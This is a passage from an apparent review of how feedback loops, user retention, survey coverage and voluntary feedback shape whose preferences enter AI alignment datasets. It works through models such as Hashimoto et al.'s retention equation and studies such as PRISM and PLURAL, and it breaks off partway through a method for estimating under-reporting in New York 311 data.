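Khenissi, Boujelbene and Nasraoui (2020) prove a more extreme result in *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery*. They define a person's blind spot as the suitable kinds of item that the person has never seen. If the recommender ranks every familiar kind above every unfamiliar one, and there are more familiar kinds than places in the list, the blind spot never shrinks. This conclusion follows almost directly from the ranking assumption. The proof also assumes that people discover nothing outside the recommender, although many find films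 through friends or search.

### A retention loop over 30 rounds

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model retention with one equation for each group:

users next round = users now × ν(error) + new arrivals,

where ν is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's average error rises.

Suppose an assistant has one setting for the length of its answers, from 0 (short) to 1 (long). Some users want 0 and others want 1, and each user's error is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. The setting that minimises average error equals p, the share of current users who want long answers. The error is then p² for the short-answer group and (1 − p)² for the long-answer group. Let 10% of users leave each round whatever happens, plus 80% times their error, and let 300 new users join each group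 every round:

S(next) = S × (0.9 − 0.8 × p²) + 300,

L(next) = L × (0.9 − 0.8 × (1 − p)²) + 300.

S and L are the numbers of short-answer and long-answer users, which start at 1,200 and 800.

| Round | Short-answer users | Long-answer users | Long-answer share | Short-answer users who stay | Long-answer users who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 800 | 40.0% | 77% | 61% |
| 1 | 1,226 | 790 | 39.2% | 78% | 60% |
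| 5 | 1,341 | 729 | 35.2% | 80% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,523 | 639 | 29.5% | 83% | 50% |
| 20 | 1,947 | 510 | 20.7% | 87% | 40% |
| 30 | 2,254 | 465 | 17.1% | 88% | 35% |
| Eventually | 2,561 | 439 | 14.6% | 88% | 32% |

The gap grows slowly at first, then faster, then settles because new users keep arriving. By then, 300 of the 439 long-answer users have just joined, and most of them will leave within a round. The usual business measures would look good throughout. Total users rise from 2,000 to 3,000, and average error falls from 0.24 to about 0.13 because the users with the largest errors leave. But the long-answer group's error doubles, from 0.36 to 0.73.

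Whether the gap grows depends on how strongly people respond to quality. For groups of equal size with equal errors, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balance is unstable if

ρ × |ν′| / K > 1 − ν.

Here ρ measures how much the groups' errors change when their shares change, |ν′| is how steeply retention falls as error rises, K is the number of groups, and 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave each round. In the example, ρ is 1, |ν′| is 0.8, and K is 2, so the left side is 0.4. At equal shares 30% of users leave, so the right side is 0.3 and any small imbalance grows. The two groups can start out equal in size and quality of service, because chance fluctuations are enough to start the loop.

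### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation as a remedy. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the recorded cases. The robust version minimises the highest average error that any reweighting of those cases could produce, within a set limit on how much the weights may change. This highest average is the robust error. If a group makes up 20% of users, counting its cases five times and everyone else's zero times gives the group's own average error. When the limit allows that reweighting, the group's error can't exceed the robust error, so reducing the robust error lowers the upper bound on the group's error. The developer needs a lower bound on the smallest group's share of users but doesn't need to know who belongs to that group.

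In practice, training ignores every case whose error is below a threshold η and squares the excess of the others:

minimise the average of max(error − η, 0)².

In the answer-length example, minimising the worse-served group's error would hold the setting at 0.5. Both groups would lose 30% of their users each round, and the long-answer share would rise from 40% to 48% in five rounds. But the service would settle at 2,000 users instead of 3,000, so a company that cares only about its total number of users would have no reason to make the change.

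Hashimoto and colleagues also derive a condition that keeps a group's share of users above a chosen minimum. The highest leaving rate the condition allows for that group is roughly the lowest leaving rate of any group, multiplied by that group's share of new arrivals and divided by the minimum share. If the best-served users leave at 10% a round, a group that supplies 30% of arrivals can lose up to 20% of its members each round and still keep a share of at least 15%. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice.

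Robust training can also give weight to the wrong cases, because a mislabelled or malicious record has a high error and looks much like a record from a badly served minority. The method assumes the recorded labels are correct and, like inverse propensity weighting, cannot help a group with no cases left in the data.

### The autocompletion study

To test the remedy with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocompletion systems from 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and others in what they call Standard-American English. They trained one ordinary and one robust model at each of five levels of African-American English in the training data, from 10% to 90%. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed 1,000 tasks, retyping ten tweets per task in one of the two dialects with help from one of the ten models. They then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use the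 suggestions for their own writing.

The researchers treated that yes-or-no answer as retention and used it to simulate many rounds of departures and retraining. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. Workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words.

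The workers' reactions are real, but nobody used the system over time or left it, and the later rounds come entirely from the retention equation. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so a worker's answer may differ from that of someone who writes in the dialect every day. The study gives much stronger evidence that training data affects satisfaction than that satisfaction affects whether users leave.

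### Language models trained on their own output

Retraining a language model can add another source of drift, because the training data may include the model's own earlier answers. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combined this with a retention loop in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. They trained each generation of models on the previous generation's continuations of news articles. To imitate users leaving, they cut the disadvantaged group's share of the articles from 40% to 22% over three generations. The researchers set this decline as an input to the experiment, which involved no users.

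In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of continuations that a classifier judged right-leaning rose from 56% to 71%. For a neutral model, it should be about 50%. When human-written text replaced the model's output, with the same falling share, the right-leaning share reached only 60%. Most of the increase therefore came from the model's training on its own writing.

A comparison using Llama 2 better isolates the effect of simulated users leaving. Starting from 58%, the right-leaning share reached 74.0% when the disadvantaged group shrank and 74.6% when its share stayed fixed at 40%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the feedback speeds up the growth of bias, but this comparison provides little evidence that losing users contributed to that growth. In a preliminary test with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the bias did not grow, going from 63% to 61%.

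On mathematics problems, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard questions narrowed over the generations, partly because the models became less accurate overall. A shrinking gap between groups is therefore not by itself evidence that the worse-served group is better off.

Keeping old data in the training set slowed the rise in bias on the news task but did not reverse it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains why a small supply of real data can stabilise training. If a tenth of the examples for a given kind of prompt are real and the latest model wrote the rest, an ideal learner moves a tenth of the way back towards the real distribution each round. This argument holds only if every relevant kind of prompt remains in the data. If the people who asked certain questions have left, real data about other questions does not replace theirs. *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*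 (2024) finds that retraining only on current users works poorly when users choose between services, and studies models that keep a memory of past users.

There is less evidence from real deployments, and it is less direct. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat model improved over successive batches of preference data. Reward models trained on earlier batches predicted later choices with only about 55–60% accuracy for static chats and 50–55% for interactive ones. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The recorded preferences evidently changed between batches, but the change could come from differences in the people, the tasks or the answers being compared.

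In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released and stayed lower, although it increased over time in some cases. The researchers interpret the falls as a sign that models and users reinforce each other's beliefs. This loop differs from one in which badly served people leave, and readers cannot tell from a count of concepts who has stopped writing.

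### Alternatives, price, habit and new arrivals

In the retention equation, departures depend only on quality and a fixed background rate. Real users also leave because of price, a change of job or a better rival. Suppose that in the answer-length example, the share of users who leave each round is 25% regardless of quality, plus only 20% times their error. At equal shares the leaving rate is still 30%, but from the same start, the long-answer share now rises instead of falling, from 40% to 47% after five rounds and 49% after ten. Two services with the same overall turnover can therefore move in opposite directions, depending on why people leave.

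Rival services also change the outcome. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) prove that when users move towards the services that suit them and each service retrains on its own users, the market typically settles with each group using a single service. A second assistant could specialise in long answers, and then both groups would get exactly what they want. The first company's log would still contain hardly any long-answer users, and it would not show whether the missing users had found a better service or given up.

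In simulations with 50 groups, adding competing services reduced total error but left some groups worse off. Dean and colleagues also allow for habit, such as a group always giving 20% of its use to one service. This habit guarantees the group a minimum presence in the service's data, however poor the service is.

In the example, new users keep a group from vanishing because they come equally from both groups. If people join because their friends did, new users will resemble current ones and may sustain the imbalance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a recommender in which the probability that a new user belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. The system can settle at an unequal split even though the initial data had no bias against either group.

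### Telling a loop from a stable gap

An operator can't identify a loop from a group's share over time alone. In the answer-length example, the long-answer share settles at 14.6%, with 68% of the group leaving every round. A service that lost 30% of both groups each round would have the same constant share if long-answer users made up 14.6% of its arrivals. An operator can distinguish these cases by following each month's new users and recording how many in each group join, stay and leave.

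Unequal departure rates don't prove that people left because of quality. The records would also need to include the price each person paid, the launch dates of rivals, and the reasons people gave for leaving, including answers from those who no longer use the service. The operator should measure quality on a fixed set of questions from both groups, since ratings from current users could improve just because dissatisfied users have left.

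A randomised test could check each link of the loop. For several months, the operator would give randomly chosen members of the worse-served group a version that suits them better. If more of them stayed than members of a comparison group using the ordinary version, quality affects retention. The operator would then train one model on data that included the extra people who stayed and another on data without them. Both models would be tested on the fixed questions. If the first model served the group better, retention also affects quality. A loop needs both effects, and together they must be strong enough to outweigh ordinary turnover.

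## Surveys and usage data: whose preferences enter alignment datasets

Retention models follow people who join a service and then leave it. A company's own records contain nothing about the many people who never join. Population surveys include these people, so surveys can show how people whose preferences enter alignment data differ from everyone else.

### Who uses AI assistants

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they ever use AI chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don't people use chatbots?*). Use fell with age, from 66% among people aged 18 to 29 to 61% at ages 30 to 49, 42% at ages 50 to 64 and 23% at 65 and over. White, Black and Hispanic adults differed little (46%, 49% and 49%), while 70% of English-speaking Asian adults used chatbots.

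Reported AI use also rises with income and education. In June 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the respondent's household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% said yes. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), the share ranged from 40.2% in households earning under $25,000 to 76.7% in those earning $150,000 or more. It was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school and 55.8% among those with some college education. These figures overstate personal use because they include people who don't use AI themselves but live with someone who does.

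Regular use is less common but growing quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. These people, like the heaviest raters of films, have a large influence on any log that counts conversations instead of individuals.

All these figures describe the United States. An AI company can compare countries by counting conversations, but its records cover only its own users, so a low count for a country could reflect poor internet access, a blocked service, a popular local rival or a lack of interest.

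### People without access and people who decline

Pew asked the non-users about five possible reasons for not using chatbots:

| Reason | Major reason | Major or minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 83% |
| Concerned about how companies will use their personal information | 54% | 79% |
| Don't trust chatbots to be accurate | 45% | 76% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 55% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 14% |

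The list leaves out price, a poor internet connection, disability and language, so the survey cannot measure how many people lack access in the narrow sense. The closest item is not knowing how to use a chatbot, which about 15% of all US adults (29% of the 51% who don't use one) give as a major reason for not using one. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about nine in ten adults had heard of chatbots, but only about one in five were highly confident in their ability to use them.

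Most non-users seem to be declining to use chatbots rather than lacking access, though many people probably fit both descriptions. People who decline may still need help. Someone who avoids chatbots because of privacy, for example, may struggle to understand a letter from a hospital. The reasons for declining also bear on how an assistant should behave. If worries about privacy and accuracy keep people away, preference data from users will underrepresent the people who care most about both, and the labels will be missing not at random.

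Of the non-users, 21% said they were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 67% said they were unlikely to. The 21% make up about 11% of all adults.

### How the main datasets recruit people

The earliest preference datasets came from small groups of hired labellers. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained with human feedback, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers. Its developers acknowledged that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model or be affected by it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, also from 2022, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each.

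Open websites reach more people, but their participants are self-selected. OpenAssistant contains conversations and ratings by volunteers, mostly in English and Spanish. Chatbot Arena invites visitors to compare answers from two AI models, and WildChat logs people's conversations with a public chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the users of Chatbot Arena and WildChat as narrow communities whose conversations are mostly about coding and other practical tasks.

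PRISM recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It included samples matched to the US and UK censuses by age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 separate studies in other countries. Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset by hiring 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling company. PLURAL (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to turn people's answers to existing population surveys into preference data.

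| Dataset | People | Countries and languages | Recruitment | Who writes the prompts | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Almost entirely English | Hired labellers | Mainly users of OpenAI's service | Very small, unrepresentative group |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Mostly English and Spanish | Open sign-up | Volunteers | People without the time or interest to contribute |
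| Chatbot Arena | Website visitors | Open to anyone online | Self-selection | Visitors | Few people outside technical communities |
| WildChat | Chatbot users | Open to anyone online | Logged conversations | Users | Same as Chatbot Arena |
| PRISM | 1,500 | People born in 75 countries; English | Paid online participants, partly matched to censuses | Participants | Mostly White, Western and educated |
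| Community Alignment | 3,603 | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India; 66% of comparisons not in English | Hired annotators, with balanced subsets | Researchers and annotators | Other countries; subsets not balanced by education or region |
| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents | 20 countries; English | Sample from national surveys | Language models | Respondents never judged an AI answer |

A sample can cover many countries and still be lopsided. Americans and Britons make up over 40% of PRISM's 1,500 participants, while only 60 participants came from Asia outside the Middle East and 118 from Africa. Community Alignment covers far fewer countries but includes many more people from Brazil and India, who could write in Portuguese and Hindi.

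Community Alignment has 3,603 annotators, of whom 2,215 are in subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The dataset's annotators are not the nationally representative samples, totalling 15,000 people, that YouGov recruited for a separate survey by the same researchers.

PRISM's participants were also unusually experienced with AI. When they joined in late 2023, 77% had used a language model directly, compared with 49% of US adults who said in 2026 that they ever use a chatbot. The questions and countries differ, but people who do online studies for pay are probably more comfortable with new software than most. Even so, PRISM included 259 participants who said they had never used a language model directly, a group that would be missing from a chatbot's feedback log.

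### Turning survey answers into preference data

PLURAL draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. Interviewers usually speak to respondents face to face, so the survey can reach people who have never used a chatbot. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They then produced about 500,000 comparisons in three steps:

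1. Give a language model the respondent's demographic profile and answers to a set of related questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are.
2. Have the model write a user's request, an answer that fits the respondent's values and a contrasting answer.
3. Have a model expand both answers until they read like replies from an AI assistant.

The respondents never saw these requests or answers, so the preferred answer is a language model's prediction of what they would choose. That prediction may be wrong even when the survey recorded their views accurately. For example, a parent who says obedience is important in children may still want gentle advice from an assistant about a toddler's tantrums.

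The researchers checked whether national differences remained after the conversion. For 500 respondents from five countries, a simple classifier identified the person's country with 89.4% accuracy from the original survey answers and 78.0% from the generated comparisons. Guessing would give 20%. Most of the national signal therefore remained, but the test cannot show whether respondents would agree with the answers a model chose for them.

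Agarwal and colleagues also trained models on PLURAL and measured how far their responses differed from country profiles in a separate study of cultural values. Training on PLURAL reduced the average difference by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. People in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values than those of baseline models. The researchers had also planned human evaluations in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few participants there. The dataset was meant to include people whom online recruitment misses, yet its human evaluation depended on online recruitment and left out two of the five planned countries.

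### Missing judgments and missing tasks

People who don't use an assistant are missing from its data in two ways. They don't judge its answers, and they don't write any of its prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, write the basic goal of training in a form that separates the two:

maximise the average of r(x, y), with x drawn from ρ and y from π(· | x).

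Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the assistant's way of answering, r is the reward and ρ is the distribution of prompts. A representative panel that judges active users' prompts can correct the distortion in r caused by missing judgments, but not the distortion in ρ caused by missing tasks.

Suppose 90% of active users' prompts are about coding and 10% are about claiming state benefits, while the target population would ask about each equally often. A developer has to choose between two versions of an assistant:

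| | Helpful coding answers | Helpful benefits answers | Average over active users' prompts | Average over the population's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| Version B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The table gives the judgments of a representative panel. Active users might be more familiar with official forms and find 60% of version A's benefits answers helpful, which would raise its average to 87%. Using the panel's judgments instead lowers the average to 85%, but version A still appears better than version B. The developer would choose B only after also correcting the mix of prompts.

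Reweighting could do that here, but only because active users wrote some benefits prompts. The mix of prompts matters partly because developers usually choose between whole models, and changes that improve one kind of answer can make another worse. If a developer could improve each kind separately, the mix would matter less, because an assistant could then give its best answer to every kind of prompt that appeared in training.

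PRISM offers some evidence on how much people's prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether gender, age, ethnicity, religion or region of birth predicted a person's choice of topic. They found significant associations in 11% of the tests, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, for example, and Black participants asked less about climate change than White participants.

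These differences were modest. Of the small groups of closely related prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as random sampling would produce. However, participants were paid to think of something to discuss, and the instructions for two of the three conversation types steered them towards values or controversy. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the everyday tasks people bring to an assistant, which depend on their job, health and paperwork.

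Some people with a stake in an assistant's answers would not write prompts even if everyone had access. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who uses a language model to take clinical notes. The patient depends on the notes being right but doesn't use the model, so recruiting a wider range of doctors would not add the patient's judgment to the dataset.

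### Letting different groups choose the model

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to test whether the choice of raters affects other people. Ideally, they would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback. Instead, they let groups choose among 21 existing models:

1. Draw a group of participants at random, and select the model with the highest average rating in that group.
2. Calculate that model's average rating in a wider population, as a measure of the population's welfare.
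3. Repeat with many random groups, and compare the results for different ways of drawing them.

Some groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative US sample, and others contained 100 men, 100 White participants or 100 people aged 45 or over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population rated poorly. Groups of men also chose worse models for the population than mixed groups of the same size. The men's choice was at least as likely as the mixed groups' choice to fall below any given minimum level of welfare.

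The choices made by groups of White participants were better for the US population as a whole than those of representative groups, but worse for non-White participants. A developer looking only at average welfare would therefore have preferred the less representative raters. No model suited everyone. When the most popular model was among the answers offered (usually four), participants chose it only 45% of the time on average.

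The UK sample gave similar results, as did a version of the analysis that filled in missing ratings. Still, the US sample had only 230 people, and the researchers matched it to the census on only three characteristics. The experiment also can't separate the effect of missing judgments from the effect of missing tasks. Men may have chosen differently because they liked different answers or because they asked about different things.

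Rankings also varied with topic. Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, even when Kirk and colleagues compared only the 14 models in both datasets and gave each pair of models equal weight. The datasets differed in people and topics, but also in format, since PRISM instructed its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

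Rankings also varied by region. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. These groups were small, and rankings from random samples of 100 people varied considerably, so chance may explain much of the regional difference.

### Training models on different groups

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on the ratings of different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The groups rated items from the same pool of 1,761 prompts and answers, so differences in tasks cannot explain the results.

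Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, where they normally describe changes in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself. Of the 20 possible effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity on the five qualities, only seven were statistically significant. Only age affected ratings of helpfulness, the quality that preference data are most often collected to measure.

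The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from each group and repeated the comparison with seven base models:

| Ratings used for training | Comparison group | Quality measured | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points |
| White | Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points |
| Female | Male | Lower toxicity | 3.4 points |

In each case, the model trained on ratings from the group that had judged the original answers more harshly scored better. Harsh ratings may give the model more to correct. A better score doesn't mean members of the other group would prefer that model. The effects may also be larger than usual, because Ali and colleagues compared groups on the qualities where their ratings had already differed.

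How the researchers processed the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority view, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale. People within the same group often disagreed too. Their agreement on toxicity scored between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so a single representative from each group would be a poor substitute for a proper sample.

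An earlier experiment, *Whose Preferences?* (2024), asked people to compare how a moderator should treat two sentences. Their judgments of fairness varied with age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity. Models trained on different groups' judgments differed significantly in accuracy on the same test set, and combining the models by majority vote improved accuracy for several groups.

### Averages that hide disagreement

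Other research has found little difference between demographic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between possible actions in everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. All the recorded groups chose actions that showed a given personality trait about equally often. Most of the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result gives little reason to expect the same agreement worldwide.

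Similar averages can also hide disagreement about particular cases. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure of 50%.

*Whose Gold?* (2026) examined two datasets in which experts and crowdworkers had judged the same pairs of answers. The two groups preferred opposite answers in 9.2% of cases in one dataset and 8.5% in the other, excluding cases that needed a tie-breaking rule. Their majority labels, which could also be ties, differed in 23.6% and 30.5% of cases, respectively. Yet both groups' labels ranked the AI models in the same order.

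Someone who only wants to find the best of a few models could reasonably use either group of raters. A reward model is trained on individual comparisons, so the choice of raters can affect it even when the ranking stays the same. *Whose Gold?* also found enough variation in win rates to expect the order to change when more than a handful of models are ranked.

### Preferences that the available answers cannot reveal

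Even a representative group can only choose among the answers it sees, just as viewers can only click on the films they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a person who tells a chatbot about a bereavement. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, the data will show which secular answer people prefer but not that some wanted a religious one.

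The researchers surveyed 15,000 people, asking them to choose among answers to prompts that reflected different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose English answers covered only 41% of people's value preferences. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from the same model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed "survival" values, which emphasise physical and economic security.

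Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with an AI judge that consistently favoured one kind of value. The judge chose among the original PRISM answers, and models trained on its choices barely moved towards that value. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70–90% of comparisons. The same AI judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment is better evidence about the range of answers needed than about how satisfied people would be. It does show that recruiting more diverse raters may achieve little if all the answers they see are alike.

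### The case for active users and experts

Active users have an advantage as raters because they know the product. They bring real tasks, notice when a new version handles them worse, and may spot a fluent but empty answer that would impress a beginner. Someone who has never used a chatbot may have to imagine what help they would want from one. For a programming tool aimed at professional developers, current users may closely match the target population.

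This argument is weaker for an assistant meant for the general public. Regular users can explain why they keep using it, but they are poorly placed to explain why someone else gave up after one attempt. Their experience is useful for finding faults in how the assistant handles their own tasks. It can't replace the judgments and tasks of people the product has so far failed to attract.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles raters might have. They may extend the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers could review, provide evidence about some independent fact, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave. A developer may want raters who resemble the designers if the raters' role is only to extend the designers' judgment. For evidence about a safe drug dose, a pharmacist is more useful than a random sample of the public.

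Representation matters most when raters have the authority to decide how an assistant should respond. For example, no fact about medicine or programming settles how it should talk about religion after a death. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, because nobody elected the raters, their only claim to authority in such cases is that they are a random and representative sample. Many answers call for both expert and representative judgment. A pharmacist can check whether advice about a medicine is correct, and a broad sample of patients can say whether they understood it.

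### Privacy choices and business accounts

Rules about which conversations a company may use for training can change the sample further. If users can refuse permission, and those who worry about privacy refuse more often, the training data will underrepresent their prompts and judgments. This is plausible because Pew found that 54% of non-users have major concerns about their personal information, and some users probably share those concerns.

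Leaving out business customers' conversations would mainly remove work tasks from the data. In the Census Bureau survey, 20.9% of respondents said someone in their household had used AI to help with work. Suppose 400 of an assistant's 1,000 conversations are about work, and 300 of those come from business accounts. If the company excludes business accounts, work makes up 100 of the remaining 700 conversations, or 14% instead of 40%. Reweighting could restore the share to 40%, but freelancers and others who use personal accounts for work would then represent the employees of large organisations.

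## Records of voluntary feedback: who reports and who stays silent

A company with permission to train on a conversation may still not know whether the answers helped, because most people never rate an answer or write back to correct it. Those who do are volunteers, and their reasons for responding affect what the feedback contains.

### Why some users respond

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, draw on research in psychology that treats giving feedback as a trade-off between costs and benefits. As a simple model, a person who knows how to report a problem does so if

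E + p × B > C,

where E is the satisfaction of expressing a feeling, p is the chance that the report leads to an improvement, B is what the improvement would be worth to the person, and C is the time and effort of reporting. When a rating is one of millions, p is tiny, so strong feelings and spare time probably decide most cases. Confidence matters too, because people act on what they believe p to be.

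Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 8,000 slightly prefer a plain tone and 2,000 strongly prefer a warm one. If 0.5% of the first group and 10% of the second write to the company, it receives 40 messages favouring a plain tone and 200 favouring a warm one. This vocal minority, a fifth of the users, sends 83% of the feedback. They could still be right about which tone the company should choose. If the wrong tone harms each of them ten times as much as it harms anyone else, choosing the plain tone does more total harm (20,000 units against 8,000). But the company can't infer the strength of their need from the number of messages, because people with more spare time also write more often.

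Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 users of AI assistants to find out what keeps people from giving feedback. They counted both ratings and corrections typed into the chat as feedback. Eleven of the interviewees were experienced users from technology companies and universities. These users often knew that an answer was wrong but found it hard to explain why, so they repeated the request, started again or fixed the answer themselves. One stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. The worst conversations may therefore produce no complaint, because the user has already given up.

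The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, had little experience with complex tasks and used assistants for things like medical questions and language learning. Four of them had not known they could give feedback. Sixteen people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the result suggests that feedback records may leave out inexperienced users and the tasks they bring. In a second study, 20 people tried both ChatGPT and a version that helped them describe problems. They gave more frequent and better feedback with the second, so whether users give feedback depends partly on the interface.

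### Finding a way to report

In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (October 2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues, in collaboration with the shopping site eBay, inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. Some of the others accepted feedback on their website but not in their mobile app, which would exclude people who only have a phone.

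Feedback buttons were harder to find when users had to hover over an answer, open a menu or press and hold. Meta's hearts require a press and hold, so they may overrepresent people who know that gesture. Nearly all the products asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback or asked for it in as much detail, so the ratio of complaints to praise depends partly on the feedback form.

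The researchers then designed a feedback tool and tested it with 13 eBay users, asking each to imagine a problem and report it. People reporting an unhelpful answer went straight to the thumbs. Some people reporting a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs and looked for a "report" option or customer support. A company that trains on thumbs alone could therefore miss some of the most serious failures. Existing products make this worse because the reasons they list for users to choose from always cover quality but only sometimes cover bias, harm or offensive content.

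Several participants doubted that anyone would read their feedback, and seeing a tool designed for AI features made them more confident. The participants were aged 36 to 70, and each received $50. Because the researchers told them to report something, the test shows whether people can find and understand the tool, but not how many would use it unprompted.

Feedback buttons also limit what people can express. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* and concluded that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage simple, frequent comments on performance and discourage discussion among users. A group of patients, for example, cannot use them to agree on what was wrong with a piece of medical advice and report it together.

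### How often users give feedback

Published feedback rates are low, and they measure different things:

| Service | Kind of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart reactions | About 0.1% of replies |
| Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns; 2% of conversations |
| ChatGPT conversations in the WildFeedback dataset | Comments in users' own messages | 3.9% of conversations |
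| Google's internal coding assistant | Positive or negative tone in users' follow-up messages | About 8% of turns |

The first figure comes from Han and colleagues at Meta, and Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite the WildFeedback figure. The two Google figures come from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which examined nine weeks of logs from 372 software developers. They had about 6,300 conversations with the assistant and rated answers in about 120. Even if each of those 120 conversations had involved a different developer, about two thirds of the developers would have rated nothing. The study also left out anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so it excludes people who tried the assistant briefly and gave up.

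Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message. This gave a signal 13 times as often as the thumbs ratings, but about 7% of all turns were classified as negative and only 1% as positive. Users have to describe a fault to get it fixed but don't need to say thank you, so tone also records some kinds of experience more often than others. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative classifications and 69% of the positive ones.

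Feedback can be useful even when few users give it. Han and colleagues found that, among new Meta AI users, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies given hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of returning in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds. Ratings evidently provide some information about the users who give them, but much less about users who rate nothing, some of whom are content and some of whom are about to leave.

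### Duplicate reports in New York

Cities have a similar problem with calls about potholes and fallen trees. New York's 311 service receives more than three million reports a year, and a neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or residents who seldom call. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that an analyst who discards duplicate reports cannot distinguish the two explanations, another case of non-identifiability. Duplicates make this possible because, once a first report has established that a problem exists, how quickly others follow shows how readily people report it.

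The method has five steps:

1. Start a clock for each incident at its first report.
2. Stop the clock when the city inspects or repairs the problem, or after a fixed period (100 days in the main analysis) if that comes sooner.
3. Count the further reports that arrive while the clock is running, leaving out repeat reports by the same person.
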